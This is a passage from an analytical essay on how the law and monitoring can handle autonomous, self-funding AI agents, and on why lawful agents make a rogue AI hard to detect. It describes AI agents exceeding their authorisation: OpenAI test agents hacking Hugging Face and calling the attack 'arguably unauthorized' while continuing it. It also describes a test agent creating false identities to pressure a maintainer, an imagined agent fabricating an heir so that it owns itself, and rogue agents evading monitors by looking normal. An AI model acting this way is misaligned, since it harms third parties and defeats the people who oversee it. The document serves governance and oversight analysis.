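Stone and Stone also define abandonment without relying on the owner's state of mind. A working machine is abandoned if its last registered owner disclaims it or can no longer show that they control it. An agency could test for control by requiring the owner to give the machine an instruction and checking whether it obeys in time. With a monthly test, Owen's agent would have counted as abandoned in 2025, well before it met Ruth.

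The test would sometimes fail, because a thief who had taken over the agent could pass it, and so could an automatic reply set up by an owner who had since died. It would also miss every agent whose launcher never registered, and regulators would probably most like to find those launchers. Florida's experience isn't encouraging either, as Stone and Stone admit that the state seems to be failing to control its pythons.

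### Feral agents and the false heir

Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* applies the animal comparison to agents with wallets. The paper calls an agent feral when the agent keeps the abilities it had under its owner's care but no longer has an owner to restrain it. A feral animal can do great harm without anything being wrong with it. The paper cites an estimate that free-ranging cats, which are good hunters, kill 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

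They also observe that who pays for the damage an animal does depends on how the law classifies it. Owners answer for domesticated animals, while the public bears the losses from feral ones. This is too simple, because someone who abandons an animal may have committed a crime, and American courts have traditionally held the keeper of a dangerous wild animal liable even after it escapes, at least if it isn't native to the area. That tradition is a better model for Ruth's case, because if calling the agent "feral" released Owen from liability, he would benefit from having neglected it.

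Hu and Fangting invented a technical standard, ERC-42424, to prevent agents from becoming feral, and dated it 20 February 2035. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner, who can name an heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote for a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

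They then tried to defeat their own standard by playing out an imagined contest between its designers and attackers, with help from language models. The attackers bribe witnesses to register a living owner as dead so they can inherit her agents. Worse, the standard gives anyone who stands to inherit a valuable agent a motive for murder. The designers respond by requiring more witnesses and a waiting period in which the supposedly dead person can object.

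In the final round, the agent itself is the attacker, and it succeeds by obeying the rules. It buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and registers the resulting fictional human as the person who will inherit it. When the real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself, leaving every record in order but no owner for a court to summon.

The people an uncontrolled agent hires might not be guilty of much. Hu and Fangting borrow a scenario from the legal scholar Joshua Krook in which an AI commits a crime by giving small jobs to people who don't know the overall plan. None of these people has criminal intent, and legally the AI can't have it either.

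The rule in this story does not exist, so the story is not evidence that agents will do such things. Nobody has reported an agent arranging a false heir, and the agents in current tests have trouble passing identity checks. But people already register companies under borrowed names, so a dishonest launcher could supply the false owner long before an agent could. The standard is also voluntary, and Hu and Fangting acknowledge that feral agents could choose not to adopt it.

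### Making the agent itself the defendant

A human owner can die, disappear or turn out to be fictional, so it may seem simpler to let Ruth sue the agent. Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents a limited form of legal personality for this purpose, similar to a company's. The agent could hold assets, pay fines and obey court orders, but it would not have human rights. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The argument is practical and doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious or deserves anything.

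The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law might already let a program effectively control a company that has no owner. A person sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that commits the company to do whatever the program decides, and then resigns as its only member. If the company survives, it remains a legal person that can hold a bank account and make contracts. Critics doubt that it would survive, because many state laws dissolve a company that has been without members for some months. Bayern replies that the founding agreement can override such rules in some states. Two companies that owned each other might avoid the problem.

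An ownerless company would be easier for Ruth to sue than an anonymous wallet, because it would be on a public register with an address for legal papers. But she could recover only what the company had. If its wallet held $400, she would still be $8,600 short after winning her case.

The objection that launchers would hide behind their agents is therefore serious. Owen could give the agent a company and very little money, let it trade aggressively, and withdraw the profits while things went well. When the agent cheated someone, the company would be liable and he would not. The Senate analysis of AB 316 quotes legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that legal personality for AIs could let those who profited from them avoid liability. Since AB 316 prevents Owen from blaming the agent, it would be strange to let him escape liability by registering it.

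Defenders of legal personality can answer that ordinary companies create the same risk and that the law can limit it. Courts sometimes make the people behind a company pay if they have used it to commit fraud, and a legislature could require a bond large enough to cover likely claims. A $10,000 bond would cover Ruth's full loss, but it would not also cover an equal loss by a second customer.

Hu and Rong discuss another proposal, the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, a company that AIs would run and people would own. It would give Ruth a company to sue and owners to trace. Hu and Rong object that punishing the owners would not stop an agent that the owners can't control, and that the owners might take the blame for it. The second objection is less troubling if the owners chose to launch an agent without an off switch.

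Legal personality would probably help Ruth mainly in cases where she needs little help. An honest launcher might register an agent and buy insurance for it, but would probably have answered her email anyway. Qu and colleagues doubt that legal risk will deter people who launch agents anonymously, out of ideology or with criminal intentions, and those people would have as little reason to register a company as to give their names.

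Qu and colleagues prefer an approach in which courts could freeze or seize the agent's funds, while people who materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it would remain liable, especially if they had left out required safeguards. Seizing the funds would not require treating the agent as a legal person, since courts already freeze cryptocurrency belonging to unknown defendants when an exchange or issuer can carry out the order. If the agent's wallet held $2,000, Ruth could recover that much without knowing who Owen was, and claim the other $7,000 from him if she ever found out.

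## Why these agents make early signs of a rogue AI hard to read

Anyone hoping to stop a rogue AI would want to recognise it while it still runs on a few machines and has little money. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which makes early indicators essential. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also names detection and early warning as a challenge. One reason is that people now deliberately launch agents that show many of the same signs as a rogue AI.

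### What an outsider might see

If a rogue AI escaped from the company that built it, outsiders couldn't read its instructions or reasoning. They might notice that somebody is paying for a server in cryptocurrency, that new copies of a program are appearing on other machines, that an account is posting about staying alive, or that nobody answers messages to the operator.

A rogue AI would have good reason to pay in cryptocurrency, but so would a lawful agent that can't open a bank account. Alby says its OpenClaw agent rented a server with bitcoin, and the company advertised this.

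Self-copying is also an inconclusive sign that an agent has gone rogue. Spore.fun's agents produced thirteen offspring because their makers had written a rule for it, and Conway Research publishes a design for agents that set up other agents. Ordinary websites also start extra servers automatically when they get busy. A hosting company that sees a program rent a second machine and install itself there can therefore tell very little about who intended it.

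Posts about survival are probably the least useful sign of a rogue AI, though they sound the most alarming. The agent Yun emailed journalists about its "survival mechanic" because a company had given it a shrinking budget. Build or Die labels an agent "dying" when its deposit runs low. Language models are also trained on a lot of fiction about machines that want to live, so a model can write in that style without having any plan to avoid shutdown. A rogue AI with such a plan might well avoid the subject.

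Sometimes nobody can reach the operator. The matplotlib agent's operator took about six days to come forward and never gave a name. Other operators may be on holiday, in hospital or dead, or may want to stay hidden. Qu and colleagues expect some developers to release agents as open-ended experiments that are hard to trace to their builders, and compare this to the early days of Bitcoin, whose creator used a pseudonym.

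One lawful agent could easily show all four signs. The hypothetical translator described earlier pays its own bills, has copied itself across several hosts and has an operator who died. An outsider would see all four signs if it also posted that it needed customers to keep running.

### Ten thousand launched agents and one rogue

A sign of a rogue AI is less useful the more lawful agents share it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people have launched 10,000 lawful agents and there is also one rogue AI. Of the lawful agents, 5% pay for their servers in cryptocurrency, while the rogue AI has a 90% chance of doing so. An investigator flags every agent that pays this way.

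The investigator flags 500 launched agents and, on average, 0.9 rogue ones. The chance that any particular flagged agent is rogue is therefore

0.9 ÷ (500 + 0.9) = 0.18%

This figure is low even though a rogue AI is 18 times as likely as a launched agent to show the sign. The sign would have been alarming when hardly anyone launched such agents. If there were only ten of them and the rogue AI behaved the same way, the investigator would flag an average of 0.5 launched agents, and the chance that a flagged agent was rogue would be 64%.

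The investigator can look for further signs. Suppose 20% of launched agents and 95% of rogue AIs have an operator nobody can reach. Suppose also that 0.01% of launched agents and 50% of rogue AIs run on stolen model weights, the trained parameters that a company has kept private.

| Signs the agent shows | Launched agents, on average | Rogue AIs, on average | Chance that such an agent is rogue |
|---|---|---|---|
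| Pays in cryptocurrency | 500 | 0.9 | 0.18% |
| Also has an unreachable operator | 100 | 0.855 | 0.85% |
| Also runs on stolen weights | 0.01 | 0.4275 | about 98% |

The second sign is weak evidence of a rogue AI because many lawful operators are also hard to reach. Lawful experiments almost never produce the third sign, so finding it completely changes the assessment.

Multiplying the percentages assumes that the signs are independent within each group, so that launched agents that pay in cryptocurrency are no more likely than other launched agents to have an unreachable operator. That is probably false, because people who want to stay anonymous will tend to use cryptocurrency and also make themselves unreachable. If 60% of the launched agents that pay in cryptocurrency had unreachable operators, the second row would contain 300 agents, and the chance would be 0.28% instead of 0.85%.

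The 98% is even more sensitive to the assumptions behind it. With 10,000 launched agents, 0.01% is a single agent, and most likely a person stole the weights and launched it on them. A thief would have good reason to pay in cryptocurrency and hide. If this agent is certain to show the first two signs, the last row contains one launched agent instead of 0.01, and the chance drops to about 30%. The investigator would still want to catch the thief, but would be looking for a person who can switch the agent off.

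Requiring all three signs would also miss the rogue AI 57% of the time. Outsiders can seldom see which weights a machine is running. They would normally need the host to inspect the machine, or the company to realise that somebody had taken its model and say so.

The weaker signs still save work. If checking an agent takes four hours, checking every agent the first sign flags would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a year. Checking only those that show the first two signs would take about 400 hours, or ten weeks, which could be worthwhile. Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents could matter even if they are rare, pointing to early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked like fringe problems at first but had lasting effects.

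### What the crowd does to the people watching

The 500 lawful agents on the investigator's list are false alarms, and each one takes up four hours of the investigator's time. If a hosting company shuts down everything on the list without checking, 500 people lose an experiment or a small business, and the company stops at most one rogue AI.

False alarms also lead people to stop checking. An observer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.8% of the time. Checking the flags in random order would mean clearing about 250 lawful agents, on average, before reaching the rogue one, and by then the observer might be less careful. Interviewees in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which examines whether public information can reveal a loss of control, described a similar problem among people who supervise agents and oversee them less well as the agents prove useful. A rogue agent may then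 go unnoticed even if it doesn't hide.

A rogue AI that wants to hide can do so among lawful agents. *Signals in the Noise* argues that a capable agent "needs only to look normal", not to be invisible. When few agents ran unattended, looking normal meant passing for a person. Now an agent can admit to being an AI, call itself an art project, and still look normal. If honest experiments carried a plain notice, a rogue AI, or a criminal running an agent for profit, could easily copy it. This is still a prediction about what agents could do, though it requires less ingenuity from them than most such predictions do.

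The fourth effect is that nothing visible happens when an operator dies or loses interest. If an operator who checks an agent every Sunday dies on a Tuesday, the first difference comes five days later, when a message that nobody else was expecting doesn't arrive. This is also why outsiders can't reliably count abandoned agents.

People who watch for rogue AI usually look for an event, such as a break-in or an escape. An abandoned agent may never produce one. It could drift slowly from honest selling into fraud, as Qu and colleagues warn a profit-seeking agent might, and the person best placed to notice would already be gone.

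These problems need different remedies. Better tests would reduce false alarms, which would help keep observers alert. But better tests would not expose an agent with a convincing cover story or reveal that an operator had died.

### The agents OpenAI did not know it had loose

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had worked out that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, but it did not know which model was involved or whose it was. The company said that someone might have got around the safety limits of a commercial model or used an open-weight model that had none.

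Both guesses were reasonable but wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had reduced the safeguards on its models to test how well the models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July pointed to unusual activity on the company's own systems, and by 20 July the company had connected that activity to the break-in and concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

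On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the intrusion as a sign that hacking was moving from AI-assisted to AI-led. That was accurate, but readers had no way to tell whether the agents belonged to a criminal gang, a careless hobbyist or nobody.

For more than a week, then, the company that owned the agents did not know what they were doing, even though it had lawyers and a security team. The agents were neither abandoned nor self-funding, and the company could have stopped them at any time if it had known. Who owns an agent and whether the owner knows what it is doing are separate questions, and Hugging Face could not answer either.

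Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents communicating in an unauthorised way, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing.

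This looks like the effect of too many false alarms. People running a hacking test expect agents to do suspicious things, so one more suspicious thing is easy to dismiss. OpenAI, however, says that the people who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' communication or understand its importance. The published accounts are consistent with both failures: people may have dismissed some information and never received other information. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

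Reporters quickly settled on the word "rogue" for what had happened, and Fatimah (2026) used it in the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, objects that such language suits AI companies, because people who think of agents as independent will put less blame on those who built them. He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said of a similar case at Anthropic that the agents were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do".

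That would be too generous to OpenAI's agents. Nobody told them to enter another company's systems, and in one excerpt OpenAI published, an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" while continuing with it. But Ahmed is right to worry about responsibility, because an agent can be rogue while its owner remains fully responsible for it.

Ahmed also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that an agent in one of its tests had created false online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused. To that maintainer, the episode would have looked much like what happened to Shambaugh. Neither maintainer could have learned from the account itself whether a hobbyist was behind it, as in Shambaugh's case, or a government laboratory.

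### Whether companies can simply look the agents up

A sceptic could reply that although outsiders may be confused, the companies supplying these agents should together be able to identify most of them quickly. The model's provider receives every request and bills a customer for it. The hosting company knows which machine the program runs on, and public blockchains keep a permanent record of payments.

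This is probably right for most agents. An ordinary agent uses a commercial model and a rented server, and somebody's name is on both accounts. The OpenAI incident offers some support, because the company needed only about a day to connect the alert on its own systems with the break-in at Hugging Face. Fast identification would also help in the worked example. If companies could clear 95% of the 500 flagged launched agents, 25 would remain, and the chance that a remaining flagged agent was rogue would rise from 0.18% to about 3.5%.

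But the remaining 25 would be the difficult ones. Some would run open-weight models and have no model provider, and others would spread their requests over several providers, as the matplotlib agent did. To piece those requests together, competing companies would have to share customer records, which privacy law may restrict. A payment trail on a blockchain can end at an anonymous address.

Names in a log may also mislead investigators. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers how the law should tell one agent from another, describes a hypothetical investigator who finds an agent that identifies itself as a version of Claude. The name does not show that Anthropic, which makes Claude, instructed the agent, and the agent may be working for somebody else. Account records have a similar weakness. In a July update to its statement, OpenAI said its agents had used exposed login details to get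 into accounts on four outside services. Anyone who traced the activity to one of those accounts would have found its legitimate holder, who had nothing to do with the attack.

Providers can also misread the requests they receive. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's logs with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. A filter that can confuse those two will also have trouble telling a lawful experiment in self-copying from an unlawful one.

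The most serious weakness of identification is that it only shows who owns an agent. OpenAI should have been the easiest case, because it was the agents' developer, model provider, host and operator, and could read the logs without anyone's permission. It still took eight days from the start of the main attack to raise the alert that exposed it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the time before the victim had a confirmed answer at about ten days. Most of that time passed before anyone noticed that there was something to look up. Somebody has to decide that an agent is worth asking about before a company can search for its owner, and the large number of lawful agents makes that decision harder.

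### Giving every agent an identifier

Several proposals would make lawful agents easier to recognise. In his Hyperdimensional essay, Dean Ball recommends giving every agent a permanent identifier, much like an American's Social Security number. Most identifiers would be traceable to a human user. Self-sovereign agents would have identifiers of their own, and could lose access to the legitimate economy if they committed crimes.

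Identifiers would help mainly by ruling out agents that aren't rogue, and would provide no new information about the rogue AI itself. Suppose 90% of the 500 flagged launched agents carried a valid identifier and the rogue AI did not. The investigator could set 450 agents aside at once, and the chance that any given remaining agent was rogue would be about 1.8%, ten times higher than before.

*Law at the Speed of AI* explains that some proposed identifiers show only that an AI agent took part in something, which does little to establish who is responsible for it. The design in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a field for the owner. It also treats attributes that two agents from the same release can share, such as a version label, as partial identifiers. A partial identifier can narrow a search, but it can also cast suspicion on every agent that uses the same software.

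One version of Ball's scheme would do this deliberately by attaching the identifier to the model, so that crimes by one self-sovereign agent could get all the others using that model blacklisted. Ball hopes this would give AI systems that do research a reason to align their successors well, and he accepts that the threshold would have to be much higher than a single crime. Even so, if the rogue AI in the worked example shared a popular open-weight model with 2,000 launched agents, blacklisting the model would punish 2,000 operators for something they had no part in.

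Identifiers also reduce privacy, because tying agents to people requires identifiers for the people too. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech while ending anonymous access to large amounts of computing. An agent that posts opinions from a large rented server falls under both principles, and somebody would have to decide which takes priority.

Little of this exists yet. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described identity schemes for agents as early-stage and listed cost, integration with existing systems and tampering among the unsolved problems. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers the whole process of a person delegating work to an agent that then delegates it further. The United States also has no federal law on AI identity.

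A working identifier system would still fail if an agent left its identifier off or stole another agent's. It would also fail if a properly registered agent went rogue, because its identifier would still be valid. If OpenAI's agents had carried identifiers into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI as soon as it detected them, but agents that were using other people's accounts were unlikely to keep their own identifiers on.

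Registration could attract more operators if it offered them something. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a tiered proposal by Werbach that gives legal protections to deployers who register fully. This would probably increase the share of lawful agents with identifiers, the number that matters most in the calculation above.

### Naming an owner

An identifier is more useful if it leads to a person. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi proposes that every agent have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who sets the limits of its authority. This person could pause the agent at any time and would remain answerable even if it exceeded those limits. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly recommends that each agent inside an organisation have a designated human owner who is accountable in practice.

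An unreachable operator would be a stronger sign of a rogue agent if launched agents had named owners. In the worked example, the sign is weak because 20% of launched agents have an unreachable operator. If naming owners cut that share to 2%, only 10 launched agents would show both of the first two signs, and the chance that an agent showing both was rogue would rise from 0.85% to about 8%.

A public register of agents' operators would expose people who have reasons to stay anonymous. Shambaugh chose not to publish his clues about who ran the matplotlib agent, but with a public register anyone could have looked up the name. A register could also keep names private, forward messages to operators, and release a name only under a court order. Schiavi wants the name to be public, which would be simpler for someone like Ruth but harder on a teenager whose agent posted something stupid.

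A named owner can also be the wrong person. The owner may have died since registering, or may be a stranger who accepted $50 to sign, much like the fictional heir that defeated the inheritance standard. In a company, the owner may be an employee who is named on 400 agents and reads none of their logs. OpenAI's experience shows that even a genuine owner who can stop an agent won't do so without knowing that something is wrong.

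### Freezing the money

If an agent pays its own bills, someone could try to stop it by freezing its funds, as Ball suggests for agents that commit crimes. A token's issuer needs only a wallet address to freeze funds, so this is one of the few measures that could work on an agent with no identifier and no owner.

Freezing tokens could affect many agents, since nearly all the money Hodge traced through the x402 payment system was in USDC. But freezing works only on tokens that have an issuer, so an agent could keep its savings in bitcoin or ether and convert small amounts as bills came due. Builders who expect freezes would probably design their agents this way. Allen and colleagues list avoiding reliance on trusted intermediaries among the values of crypto as a cultural movement, and an issuer that can freeze tokens is such an intermediary.

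The larger danger is freezing the wrong agent. If issuers froze every agent that showed the first sign in the worked example, they would freeze about 556 lawful agents for each rogue one. Waiting for the second sign would reduce that number to about 117. Each mistake could leave customers without something they had paid for and a lawful agent unable to renew its server. Freezing funds only after a court order would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would give rogue agents time to move their money.

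Temporarily freezing the agents' money might help show which ones still have owners, because a living owner who suddenly can't pay the hosting bill has a strong reason to get in touch. Owners who did could explain themselves and get their money back. The remaining agents would be the abandoned ones, the rogue one and those whose owners would rather lose the money than identify themselves. This method is harsh, and it would fail with owners who rarely check their agents, since an agent might run out of money and stop before its owner noticed.

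It would also do nothing about an agent that doesn't pay for itself. OpenAI's agents had no bills to miss.

### Permissions that expire

An operator can vanish without anyone noticing, and the other measures handle this problem worst. Permissions that expire unless a person renews them address it. *Law at the Speed of AI* includes expiring credentials in a larger registration system, but a hosting company or model provider could introduce them without the rest of that system. For example, it could ask the customer every 30 days to confirm that somebody is still responsible for the agent. If nobody answered, it would suspend the agent and keep its files.

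The permission would then expire an average of about 15 days after an operator's death, if deaths fall at random within the 30 days. The hosting company would see this and know that the agent had lost its operator, or at least its operator's attention, and could suspend it before it had much time to drift. An agent that kept running elsewhere after its permission expired would deserve a closer look than one that had merely paid in cryptocurrency.

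Security specialists already recommend a version of this for other reasons. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws familiar lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, including closer monitoring of the accounts that programs use and short-lived credentials, which limit the harm a stolen password can do. Software can renew a password every day, but confirming that an operator is alive and paying attention is useful only if a person does it.

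The main drawback of monthly renewals is that some lawful agents would stop by accident. If 1% of the 10,000 operators missed a renewal each month, 100 agents would stop, perhaps including one that reminds somebody to take medicine. A warning and a grace period would prevent some of this, but would also let abandoned agents run longer. At two minutes per renewal, the 10,000 operators would also spend a total of 4,000 hours a year on renewals, about twice the time needed to investigate every agent flagged by the first sign.

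People would soon try to save those two minutes. An operator could write a script to click the button, or tell the agent to click it, and either could keep renewing the permission long after the operator had died. The hosting company could require something harder to automate, such as a phone call or an identity check, but that would cost more, and some customers would move to hosts that didn't require it. An agent running on its own hardware would have no hosting company to require any check.

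Expiry dates also don't help detect an owner who is present but mistaken. If OpenAI's test had needed renewing in early July, the company would presumably have renewed it, since it restarted the test after repairing the damage from the outage.
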